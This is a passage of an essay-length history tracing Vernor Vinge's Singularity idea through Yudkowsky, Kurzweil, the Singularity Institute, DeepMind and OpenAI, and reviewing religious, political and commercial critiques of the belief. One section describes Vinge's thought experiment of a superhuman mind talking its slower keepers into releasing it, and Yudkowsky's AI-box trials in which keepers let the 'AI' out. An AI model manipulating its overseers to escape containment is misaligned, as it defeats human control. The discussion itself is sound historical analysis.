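The email list also brought together people who later became influential. In 1998, for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including I. J. Good, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion ran on the list for two weeks.

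Hanson wanted to examine one person's theory closely because conversations about the Singularity tended to wander, but this one wandered too. Vinge reduced his claim to saying that a few more years of progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that people would understand the resulting progress less well than past advances. Hanson concluded that Vinge had no detailed theory to test and gave up trying to centre the discussion on him. Two days later, after Yudkowsky had named Moravec and Drexler as fellow believers in a strong Singularity, Hanson (1998) asked in *Singularity* whether they all meant the same thing and why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent published analysis. Because Vinge's claim lacked detail, others could easily attach their own theories to his term.

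### Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

The best-documented case of Vinge changing someone's life is Yudkowsky's. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky (1998) described borrowing *True Names* from a library. On page 47 he read that the creation of greater intelligences would bring history to "a kind of singularity", the phrase Vinge had used in *Omni*. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." Within months he published his own essay, *Staring into the Singularity*.

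Yudkowsky is the only source for this account, but he wrote it only about two years after the event, long before he had an institute whose origins he might want to embellish, and he gave the page and paragraph. He also wrote that he had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's 1990 book about cryonics, nanotechnology and mind uploading, and had dreamed of living as an uploaded mind. A teenager with those interests would probably have come across the Singularity before long anyway. In a reply to Hanson during the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge had not invented the Singularity but was "the person who noticed it".

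By his own account, which the Alignment Forum quotes, Yudkowsky asked Mark Plus for ownership of the word "singularitarian" because Plus had done little with it, and Plus agreed. Until then, believing that a Singularity would happen was enough to make someone a singularitarian. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined the word to mean someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence "and who works to that end".

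He gave rough percentages for how fully a person met the principle of activism: 25 per cent for helping when a chance arose, 50 for looking for chances, and 80 for making full-scale plans and creating chances. Another principle excluded anyone who wanted a Singularity only for themselves. A singularitarian had to accept the same fate as the rest of humanity and count another group's success as their own. Vinge had not asked for any such commitment. He had written that people were free to set the initial conditions, as a small push can start an avalanche, but that nobody could be sure which push was right.

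Some of the vocabulary in the *Principles* still came from Vinge's fiction. Yudkowsky called superintelligences "Powers" and wrote of ideas from "the Transcend", the region where the Powers live in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992).

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and expected it to give activists something to do. The institute at first aimed to bring the Singularity closer by building AI. Yudkowsky had believed that a superintelligence would be ethical and would therefore preserve and improve people. He already doubted this in 1998, when he accepted that superintelligences, or "Powers", might take humans apart "for spare atoms". He still called the Singularity the only sane course, and wrote that his commitment would hardly change as the probabilities varied between 0 and 90 per cent. Within about a year of founding the institute,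 he was worried enough to change its work.

The result was *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's book-length plan for an AI with humane goals, which Drexler and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel endorsed. *Rationality Reading Group* summarises Yudkowsky's later explanation of why he had mistakenly dismissed the possibility that most smarter-than-human AIs would lead to a worthless future. People had long rewarded him for believing that intelligence mattered more than experience or wisdom. Vinge's warnings had been freely available since 1993, three years before Yudkowsky's first essay. Vinge therefore converted Yudkowsky to the Singularity, but Yudkowsky came to fear it later, through his own work on AI.

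### Kurzweil takes up the word

Ray Kurzweil worked out his own reasons for expecting machines to match people. He had studied trends in computing for years and had formulated the law of accelerating returns by 1999. His graphs of falling prices did not depend on a theory of superhuman minds.

Kurzweil had taken the word "Singularity" from Vinge by 2001, when he used it in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, although Kahn writes that he "picked up Vinge's term" in his 2005 bestseller. The word was useful to him because an exponential curve has no natural turning point, and Vinge's term gave the curve a destination and made a memorable title.

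Kurzweil changed what the word suggested when he borrowed it. Vinge had used it for the point where forecasting fails, whereas Kurzweil used it for the outcome his forecast led to. Fisher and Severini also note that Vinge derived the outcome from human nature, arguing that competition would drive people towards superhuman machines, while Kurzweil derived it from a law of the universe. In 2001, Kurzweil called the Singularity our "destiny".

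Kurzweil also loosened the definition of a singularitarian. His 2005 book has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", as LessWrong mentions, and applies the term to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Mark Plus had used the term for people who held a certain opinion, and Yudkowsky for people who worked for a cause. People could meet Kurzweil's definition by reading a book and thinking about it, so their number could grow much faster.

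Outsiders often thought the two branches were the same. When the science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. Horgan admits in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview did not go well, and he later described Yudkowsky as "no one's follower".

### The Summits and Singularity University

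The branches met at the Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute ran from 2006 to 2012. Kurzweil helped to organise the first one, at Stanford University, and was its main speaker. The investor Peter Thiel, who gave money to the institute, also took part. The programme included doubters such as Douglas Hofstadter. Vinge, whose term gave the conference its name, appeared as a guest in 2008, fifteen years after his essay.

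In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur best known for the X Prize contests, opened Singularity University at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. It is a business that runs courses and events and does not award ordinary degrees. It aimed to prepare leaders for accelerating change and emphasized using fast-improving technologies to solve problems such as poverty and disease. Diamandis had already helped to found the International Space University in 1987, so he probably did not need Vinge's influence to think of starting a new kind of school. The name came from Vinge through Kurzweil, but the teaching gave little attention to superhuman minds.

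At the end of 2012, the Singularity Institute handed the Summit over to Singularity University, which belonged to the branch of the movement that Vinge had influenced least. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the following month. Yudkowsky, the person whom Vinge's word had influenced most, explained on his website that "Singularity" had once had a much narrower meaning but had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and that the kind he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. "So forget the word," he advised, and he went back to Good's term, "intelligence explosion".

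### The founders of the AI companies

DeepMind has the clearest connection to the Summit. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke there in 2010, while they were looking for money to start the company. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Hassabis has recalled that he expected to get only a moment with Thiel, so he talked about chess, which they both played, instead of making a pitch. The details rely on participants' memories, but the Summit's programme and the investment are documented.

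Judging by their reading, Kurzweil influenced them more than Vinge did. Legg has said that Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him around 2001 that human-level AI might arrive in the late 2020s. He had also worked for Goertzel, who endorsed Yudkowsky's book. Hassabis often recommends Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which owe nothing obvious to Vinge and in which people live comfortably alongside vastly superior machines. Elon Musk took the term "neural lace", a mesh that joins the brain to computers, from the same novels and used it to describe what became Neuralink, one of the best-known companies working towards a merger.

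OpenAI's connection to Vinge is less direct. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in human-level AI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman is only one founder, was speaking from memory, and may have been partly teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted such companies to stop. His statement still supports a chain of influence from Vinge to Yudkowsky to OpenAI, though each drew a different conclusion from the one before. Altman and Musk had also both recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) before they founded the company. Bostrom had discussed Vinge's idea on the Extropians' list sixteen years before the book was published, but the book avoids the word "singularity" because of its utopian associations.

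Jack Clark of Anthropic quoted two passages from Vinge's 1993 essay in *Inside the Event Horizon*, a lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. The passages were about how greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress and the arrival of a "new reality". Clark published the text of the lecture in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026).

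But Clark's definition, which rests on the pace of science, is closer to the remark that Ulam attributed to von Neumann than to Vinge's idea of superhuman minds. Clark also gave economists in Bangkok a milder idea than Vinge had given engineers in Ohio in 1993, because he left out Vinge's most famous prediction, that the human era would soon end. He said he would concentrate on the benefits, and in his newsletter he promised to write more about the risks.

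### How much depended on one writer

In his tribute, Noah Smith gives Vinge too much credit in some places and too little in others. Smith credits von Neumann with first imagining an intelligence explosion, but that was Good's idea. Klainerman traces today's warnings of human extinction to the *Omni* column, but the sentence he quotes from it is about a future people cannot understand. Alan Turing had also said in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage.

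Vinge credited Good with having "captured the essence of the runaway" and cited earlier fiction, including a 1966 book by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén about computers that take over from people. He based his dates largely on steady improvements in computer hardware, citing Moravec's *Mind Children*. Moravec had worked out those figures independently of Vinge, along with his account of how a surgeon might move a mind into a machine, so on this point Moravec influenced Vinge. Drexler had also written about superhuman AI and how to contain it in *Engines of Creation* (1986).

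Vinge combined these parts and added important ones of his own. He made the failure of prediction central, whereas Good had been more concerned with what the machine would do. He also gave tools that amplify human intelligence as much weight as AI. Fisher and Severini argue that his appeal to competition introduced a new mechanism and set the pattern for later writers. They propose adding a "competition explosion" to the two kinds Chalmers distinguished, an explosion of intelligence and an explosion of speed. The argument from competition has been influential in practice, because anyone who accepts it has a reason to build dangerous technology before someone else does.

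Nobody can rerun history without Vinge, but the documents allow some reasonable guesses about the organisations.

| Organisation | Its link to Vinge | Would it probably exist without him? |
|---|---|---|
| Extropy Institute, 1990 | Took the word "Singularity" from his fiction | Yes, with one fewer topic |
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | Yudkowsky says a page of Vinge decided his career | Uncertain; perhaps later and under another name |
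| Singularity Summit, 2006 | The institute ran it | Probably not in that form |
| Singularity University, 2009 | The name, by way of Kurzweil | Yes, under another name |
| DeepMind, 2010 | Met an early investor through the Summit | Probably, though with a slower start |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Altman credits Yudkowsky | Uncertain |

The Singularity Institute matters most in this list because the three entries below it with an uncertain or delayed start all depended on people it brought together. But many of those people had already met through the Extropians, whose journal began with other interests, and Kurzweil would have promoted accelerating technology under any name. Without Vinge, a movement that expected superhuman machines would probably still have existed. It might have talked more about the intelligence explosion or accelerating change, and it would have lacked a single word that people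 with conflicting theories could share.

### What his followers kept and what they dropped

Vinge thought the Singularity might go very badly. He wrote that physical extinction was possible and might not be the most frightening outcome. Superhuman minds might also keep human-level minds as components, some so devoted to a single task that people would now put them in a mental hospital. He hoped that superior beings might follow a "Meta-Golden Rule" of treating their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He attributed the rule to I. J. Good from memory and admitted in his notes that he couldn't find the source.

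He also doubted that anyone could contain a superhuman machine. Drexler had proposed to confine such machines physically or restrict them with built-in rules, and use only their results. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which a person is locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend ten years working out advice that seemed helpful but would lead to escape, while only about five minutes seemed to pass for the keepers. Rules would also fail, he argued, because a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would be less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind.

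Yudkowsky's branch developed this part of Vinge's thinking. In 2002 Yudkowsky ran two experiments by text chat in which he played an AI locked in a box and another person played its keeper. Both keepers had said beforehand that they would not let the AI out, and both let it out. Two trials with a human playing the AI prove little about a real system, and he never published the conversations, but the experiments made Vinge's worry more concrete. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its title is a much firmer prediction than Vinge made. To reach it, Yudkowsky had to give up the strong form of unpredictability, which leaves no more reason to be certain of disaster than of paradise.

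Kurzweil's followers shared Vinge's expectation of a great change but little of his dread. They preferred to see progress as a smooth curve, and hoped above all for better health and longer lives. Vinge thought immortality would be achievable if all went well, but he worried about what it would do to a mind. The commenter who remembered his contribution to *The Transhumanist Reader* wished they had tried harder to persuade him to have his body frozen, but added that he knew about cryonics "and so made his choice". Altman's tone in July 2026 was closer to Kurzweil's. Kahn quotes him as saying that he had waited for the Singularity all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world".

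Vinge agreed with Kurzweil that a gradual change would be better. In his 2005 notes he distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no clear beginning, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without warning. He saw many reasons to hope that a soft takeoff would turn out well, and cited Kurzweil and Moravec as writers who described one. He called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing", and imagined it starting as the climax of an arms race, a side effect of an innocent experiment or even a marketing success.

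Vinge's best hope for a soft takeoff was teamwork between people and computers. Better tools might let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached, even if they could not slow it down. The Internet might bring in large numbers of thoughtful people, because humanity as a whole was "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". In 1993 he had suggested networks that helped groups combine their members' knowledge without egos interfering, and decision-making software that both gave guidance to its users and took it from them. He wanted strong support for public research of this kind, since nobody could ban secret military research. Engineers have since built many such tools, but neither branch of the movement made them its main cause, as the Singularity Institute concentrated on AI and Kurzweil on putting computers inside people's heads.

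Of all Vinge's work, his followers have made least use of his interest in the possibility that he was wrong. Fisher and Severini class him among those who consider the transformation inevitable, and his claim that the Singularity will happen if it can does sound that way, but it is conditional. In September 1998 he ranked the possible futures for the Extropians' list, while calling any bet foolish. He thought a very hard takeoff in a network of many small devices was most likely. The second most likely was no Singularity, because engineers would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. He ranked intelligence amplification only third.

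In 2005 he gave that failure a mathematical form, asking what would happen if "Murphy's Law trumps Moore's Law". Perhaps the greatest possible effectiveness of software, *S*, rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, *H*:

*S* = *k* log *H*,

where *k* is a constant. To double *S*, engineers would then have to square *H*. Hardware a million times as powerful as some starting unit would have to become a trillion times as powerful. If *H* doubled every two years, *S* would gain only the same fixed amount every two years, much as in the weather forecasting that Quiggin and Thorstad described.

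Vinge listed signs of this future. Large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, and software would be too weak to support radical research on new hardware. The novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is set in such a world, where programmers dig through layers of code thousands of years old. The second sign has clearly not appeared, since AI companies in 2026 are spending heavily on new data centres. AI has also made large software projects easier.

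In his 2007 talk *What if the Singularity does NOT happen?*, Vinge described three futures without a Singularity. In one, nuclear rivalry returns and ends in a catastrophic war. In another, progress slows gently into a long golden age. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He urged people to plan for these futures even though he still thought a Singularity more likely, and he recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance against disaster on Earth.

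## Religious, political and commercial explanations of the belief

Vinge planned for a future without a Singularity, but many people who adopted his idea have been much surer of it than he was. Some critics doubt that the evidence explains this confidence and look for its source in religion, politics or business.

### A new world and a new body

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison with religious belief. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) lists three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought that reappear in popular books on robotics and AI: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that people will receive purified bodies to live in it.

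*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares the predictions of Moravec and Kurzweil to religious apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation, in which evil makes people suffer until God defeats it. Moravec and Kurzweil blame the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies within decades, and they expect evolution, rather than God, to guarantee rescue. Uploaded minds would then live for ever in a virtual world. Both men also predict a form of resurrection, in which future computers simulate dead people accurately enough to bring them back. Horgan mentioned in *Scientific American* that Kurzweil hopes to do this for his father.

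Kurzweil does little to hide the resemblance. He has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion. Geraci thinks critics overlook his honesty about this. Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, according to Fisher and Severini.

The comparison fits the other founders of the idea much less well.

| Element of an apocalypse | Kurzweil | Vinge | Good |
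|---|---|---|---|
| The body is something to escape | Yes | No | No |
| The change is certain | Yes, by a law of evolution | Only if it is possible | More likely than not |
| A new world replaces this one | Yes, and he describes it | Yes, but nobody can describe it | Machines take over invention |
| People receive new bodies | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| People live for ever | Yes | Possibly, at some cost to the mind | No |
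| The dead return | Yes | No | No |
| Good triumphs | Yes, if people meet the challenges | Humanity may die out | Only if the machine is docile |

Good came closest to promising salvation when he wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he did not promise anyone a new body or life after death. Vinge kept the idea that the world would end but did not promise a good outcome. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies Geraci's reading to today's AI, where fears of extinction accompany the promises. But if both hope and dread count as apocalyptic, the label covers almost any forecast of a very large change.

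Geraci also argues that belief in transcendent machines and mind uploading results from the apocalyptic tradition in Western culture. He contrasts this with Japan, where robots could join the sacred world without anyone having to leave the body behind. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood.

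The contrast is suggestive, but Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted the wish for mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity, so his explanation fits the belief only in hindsight. The fear of death, which is not unique to Christians, might explain much of the belief.

The philosopher John Gray (2017), in *Dear Google, please solve death*, describes the Russian cosmists, who promoted space travel as a path to immortality. They drew on the Orthodox mystic Nikolai Fedorov, and a 1920 manifesto called on the dead of the world to unite. In their case, a religious hope became a technological one. Showing that Kurzweil got his ideas from the cosmists would take further evidence, because he could have reached those ideas from his charts and his grief for his father.

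Gray also objected, in an interview with Big Think, that in projects like Kurzweil's, "what survives is not the person who once lived". This is a claim about personal identity, and its strength does not depend on whether Kurzweil's hopes are connected with religion.

Some reviewers find Kurzweil's tone religious. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, calls the law of accelerating returns "a doctrine of faith" and points to an imaginary dialogue in Kurzweil's 2024 book. A sceptic named Cassandra asks whether Kurzweil expects a neural network to exceed all human capabilities by 2029, and he replies, "Correct." Sarosiek is right that the exchange presents optimism as certainty. But the forecast can be tested in 2029, and it looks stronger now than when Kurzweil made it.

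Horgan, who calls the movement a cult, compared it to religion in response to a New York Times article, which had implied that the Singularity deserved attention because accomplished people believed in it. He answered that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith made neither resurrection nor reincarnation more credible. His reply refutes the appeal to accomplished believers but doesn't address the other arguments for the Singularity.

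### Technology as fate

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, also compares the belief to religion, but his main concern is power. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) attacks "cybernetic totalism", his term for the belief that people are only patterns of information and that ever faster computers will soon transform life and matter. Lanier objects above all to its "doctrine of historical predestination", which implies that technology develops on its own and nobody is responsible for where it goes.

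Lanier thinks this attitude changes how people judge machines. In Alan Turing's test, a computer passes if a human judge cannot tell it from a person. A pass could mean that the computer has become more intelligent, as Turing thought, or that the judge has become less so. Lanier's example is the American who borrows money he does not need because credit-rating software gives borrowers higher scores. The program is simple, but it seems to understand him because he has adapted to it.

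In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) added an economic argument. Translation software depended on examples from millions of human translators, and its operators had to collect new ones every day because language and current events keep changing. Nobody paid the translators. When a company presents such a service as an independent mind, its customers do not see the people whose work went into it. Lanier compared this to labour on a pyramid, supposedly for a god but in practice for the priests.

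Lanier gave an example from aviation in an interview with Florence Read for the website UnHerd. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed and killed hundreds of people after a flight-control system malfunctioned. He blames the system itself less than the way Boeing sold the aircraft, trained pilots and withheld information. He fears that people who think of AI as an alien creature will neglect such decisions.

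These examples support his claim that talk of inevitability can hide decisions and the people who make them. They are much weaker evidence about what machines will be able to do. Lanier told Read that AI models are "giant mash-ups of human creations", but when Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, there was no earlier human proof to draw on. A machine could depend heavily on the work of unpaid mathematicians and still surpass them.

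Kurzweil answered the manifesto in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he complained that Lanier had misdescribed his views. One of the six beliefs Lanier attributed to the totalists was that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. Like Lanier, Kurzweil rejected this belief and considered consciousness the most important question about what exists.

### The charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social effects of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the more serious political charge that the drive to build human-level AI has its roots in eugenics. They argue this in a 2024 paper, which DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym groups seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means Yudkowsky's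 community for clearer thinking, effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that the distant future matters enormously.

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics, as *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) explains. First-wave eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by influencing who had children, while those in the second wave hoped to do it with new technologies such as genetic engineering. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two because he both popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, Gebru and Torres also note that a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children, among the risks to humanity. Bostrom did list this, but he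 added that it would work too slowly to matter.

The Huxley connection is evidence about transhumanism, and so about the wish to improve human beings by merging them with machines. It is less relevant to the intelligence explosion, because Good's argument concerns machines that design machines, and its strength does not depend on Huxley. Vinge worried that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create a sinister elite.

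Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the people given the label have something in common. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares this to how much American Republicans and Democrats would seem to share to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan also thinks that much of the disagreement is about facts. Whatever their philosophy, whether people give AI priority over climate change depends on whether they expect it to threaten human survival within thirty years.

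James Hughes and Eli Sennesh reply from the political left. They regard the bundle as a kind of conspiracy theory and want a left-wing futurism that corrects the faults of these movements. They repeated their criticism on Bungacast's podcast *Are we living in fast times* (2025), which introduces Hughes as director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Geraci counts that institute among the transhumanist groups, so Hughes is defending a movement he belongs to.

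*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' method to their own language. It traces that language to twentieth-century disputes about determinism and postmillennialism, the Christian belief that a golden age will come before Christ returns. If an idea's origins could discredit it, these origins would count against Gebru and Torres as well.

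### Who would get to merge

In July 2026, Torres applied the argument to the merger. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) begins with a 1 May post in which Sam Altman said OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres compares this with Altman's older statements. In 2016 Altman said he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud, and he later signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for that purpose.

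Torres argues that uploaded people would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories so freely that the boundaries between them would blur. On this view they would be a new species, "digital posthumans", and if the future belonged to them, they would have replaced humanity. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants uploading but promises not to replace people. It is weaker against the mildest merger Altman has described, a close friendship with a chatbot.

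Torres also argues that the technology's owners will never let the masses in, citing some billionaires who live in gated communities and build bunkers. That shows a wish to live apart from others, but not a plan to refuse customers. Even without such a plan, the price could exclude most people, since mapping one human brain would now cost trillions of dollars. Kurzweil would reply that prices fall. That is a weaker answer to Torres's question about who will own the computers, because an uploaded person would always depend on whoever ran the hardware, even if it was cheap.

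None of this is evidence against the forecast. Torres treats uploading as something the rich might really get, and objects to it for that reason.

### What the companies gain

A simpler explanation is that predicting a Singularity is good for business. *The AGI Mythology*, published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that companies have made the promise of human-level AI central to their pitch to investors. It cites a March 2025 report that Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was already worth $30 billion. The company had no product on sale, so its investors were paying for its staff and a forecast.

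Horgan wondered whether Kurzweil still believed in the Singularity or just talked about it to sell books, lectures, health supplements and courses costing executives as much as $25,000. But he had found Kurzweil "all too sincere" when they debated in 2008, and he gives no evidence that this had changed.

Several company leaders have publicly warned about the dangers of AI, which would be surprising if they forecast a Singularity only to attract money. Altman said in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". That May, he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman also asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful systems. Elon Musk had signed a letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training them. By the summer of 2026, both Altman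 and Musk were saying that the Singularity had begun.

A defender of the commercial explanation can reply that saying a product might end the world also advertises its power. Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accuses some of those who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would protect their companies from new competitors. Gebru and Torres argue that the language of safety helps companies avoid accountability, according to DAIR. Musk founded his own AI company in the same year that he asked others to pause.

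Each of these answers may be true of somebody, but together they make the explanation too flexible. It fits boasts, warnings and requests for regulation equally well, so it predicts none of them. A better test of sincerity would be whether a speaker asks for something that would hurt him more than his rivals, and the requests of 2023 do not clearly pass. A pause would have held back OpenAI while Musk was catching up, and large companies can afford licences more easily than small ones.

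The timing is evidence against the idea that the leaders invented the belief to make money. Altman talked about uploading his brain in 2016, years before OpenAI had a popular product. Shane Legg of DeepMind was convinced by about 2001, and neither Good nor Vinge had an AI system to sell. Money could still have helped the belief spread without anybody lying. Investors who hope for enormous returns back founders who expect enormous changes, so sincere believers eventually run the largest companies.

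Commercial interest also helps to explain which part of the belief a company talks about. A company seeking investment has reason to promise a transformed world, but it also has reason to reassure workers and voters that its products are only tools. Torres thinks Altman meant his May 2026 message to calm people alarmed by layoffs.

### How a forecast comes to look like a fact

Fisher and Severini show how a doubtful forecast can gain authority as it passes from one group to another. Their example is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom declined to rely on Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and instead used surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century.

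About 68 per cent of the survey's respondents came from conferences that its creators had run, and the response rate was only 31 per cent. People who think human-level AI is a serious prospect are more likely to attend such conferences and to answer such questions. Many AI researchers had also absorbed the arguments that Bostrom was trying to avoid. The survey's percentages could therefore reflect Kurzweil's expectations without mentioning him. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and Peter Thiel all endorsed Bostrom's book, and readers who saw the survey's dates there would have taken them as expert judgment.

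Something similar happened with the extinction statement of 2023. Less than two weeks after it appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI a threat on a par with nuclear war. Many had, but he didn't mention that experts were deeply divided.

Believing that something is inevitable can also help make it happen. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. But belief can bring about only what is physically possible. Enthusiasm can help raise money for brain implants, but engineers would still need to learn how to write an idea into a brain.

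Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that the main questions in this debate are "not liable to scientific proof". One of them is whether intelligence can exist outside biology. Since they wrote in January 2025, AI has solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians, which is surely evidence on that question, even if people still dispute the meaning of "intelligence". Their claim is more defensible for forecasts that cover many decades, which no experiment can check in time.

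### From motive to truth

A motive for believing something can make a person's word weaker evidence for it, but does not make the belief false. Suppose a chief executive would forecast a Singularity nine times in ten if one were coming, and also nine times in ten if it were not. Her forecast should then leave a listener's estimate unchanged. If the second figure were six times in ten, her forecast should raise the odds by half. It should lower them only if she were more likely to make the forecast when it was false, and none of these explanations is evidence of that.

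The belief's resemblance to a religious hope does not refute it either. Brennan points out that through most of history only about half of all children lived to 15, while today 96 per cent do. Anyone who had promised this in 1700 would have sounded like a prophet. People have always prayed for health and long life, so any technology that provides them will fulfil a religious hope.

Motives are more useful for explaining which evidence people notice. Schmidhuber admitted that he might have picked the events that led him to 2040 because he hoped to live that long. Kurzweil expects medicine to start extending the lives of "diligent people" faster than they age by around 2030, when he will be 82. That coincidence is a good reason to check his medical evidence carefully, but it may not be typical of forecasters. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of AI predictions that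 gave dates and found no sign that people tend to place the predicted event just before the end of their own lives.

Sceptics have motives too. Lanier works for Microsoft, which sells AI, and is a musician who wants companies to pay people for the data their systems use. He is open about this, and wrote in 2000 that his refusal to treat computers like people "rests on my particular faith". He argues largely on practical grounds that people who think of AI as a tool will make better decisions. That could be true even if the machines were becoming minds, so it is a reason to adopt the belief rather than evidence for it. Geraci, a professor of religion, has a professional interest in finding religion in unexpected places, although he says that his analysis does not depend on whether the predictions are plausible. Torres is a former longtermist who came to regard the movement as dangerous, and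 so may know it unusually well but still be inclined to see the worst in it.

Modis shows how a favourite method can direct a person's attention as strongly as a hope can. He says he has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone in history. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the Internet in the United States, and the curve levelled off at about 72 per cent of the population, but the actual figure has since passed 90 per cent. He had warned that the estimate was rough. Still, someone who looks for ceilings will tend to find them early, just as Kurzweil tends to find exponentials that continue.

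Kurzweil attributes scepticism to what he calls "engineer's pessimism". In his reply to Lanier, he recalled that biochemists in 1985 had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome when others proposed to read all of it in fifteen years. At a constant pace, the work would have taken 10,000 years. If the amount read doubled every year, it would take 14, because the sum 1 + 2 + 4 and so on passes 10,000 at the fourteenth term. People absorbed in today's difficulties may well overlook such growth. But this explanation cannot show which sceptics are wrong, because an engineer who struggles with a problem every day may also be the first to know that it is not getting easier.

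In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed that most of his colleagues were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's optimism, and Fisher and Severini describe a lasting reluctance among academics to discuss such long-range questions at all. They hold universities partly responsible for leaving people in the technology industry to argue about the future largely among themselves. Historians and philosophers who might have corrected the forecasts mostly ignored them.
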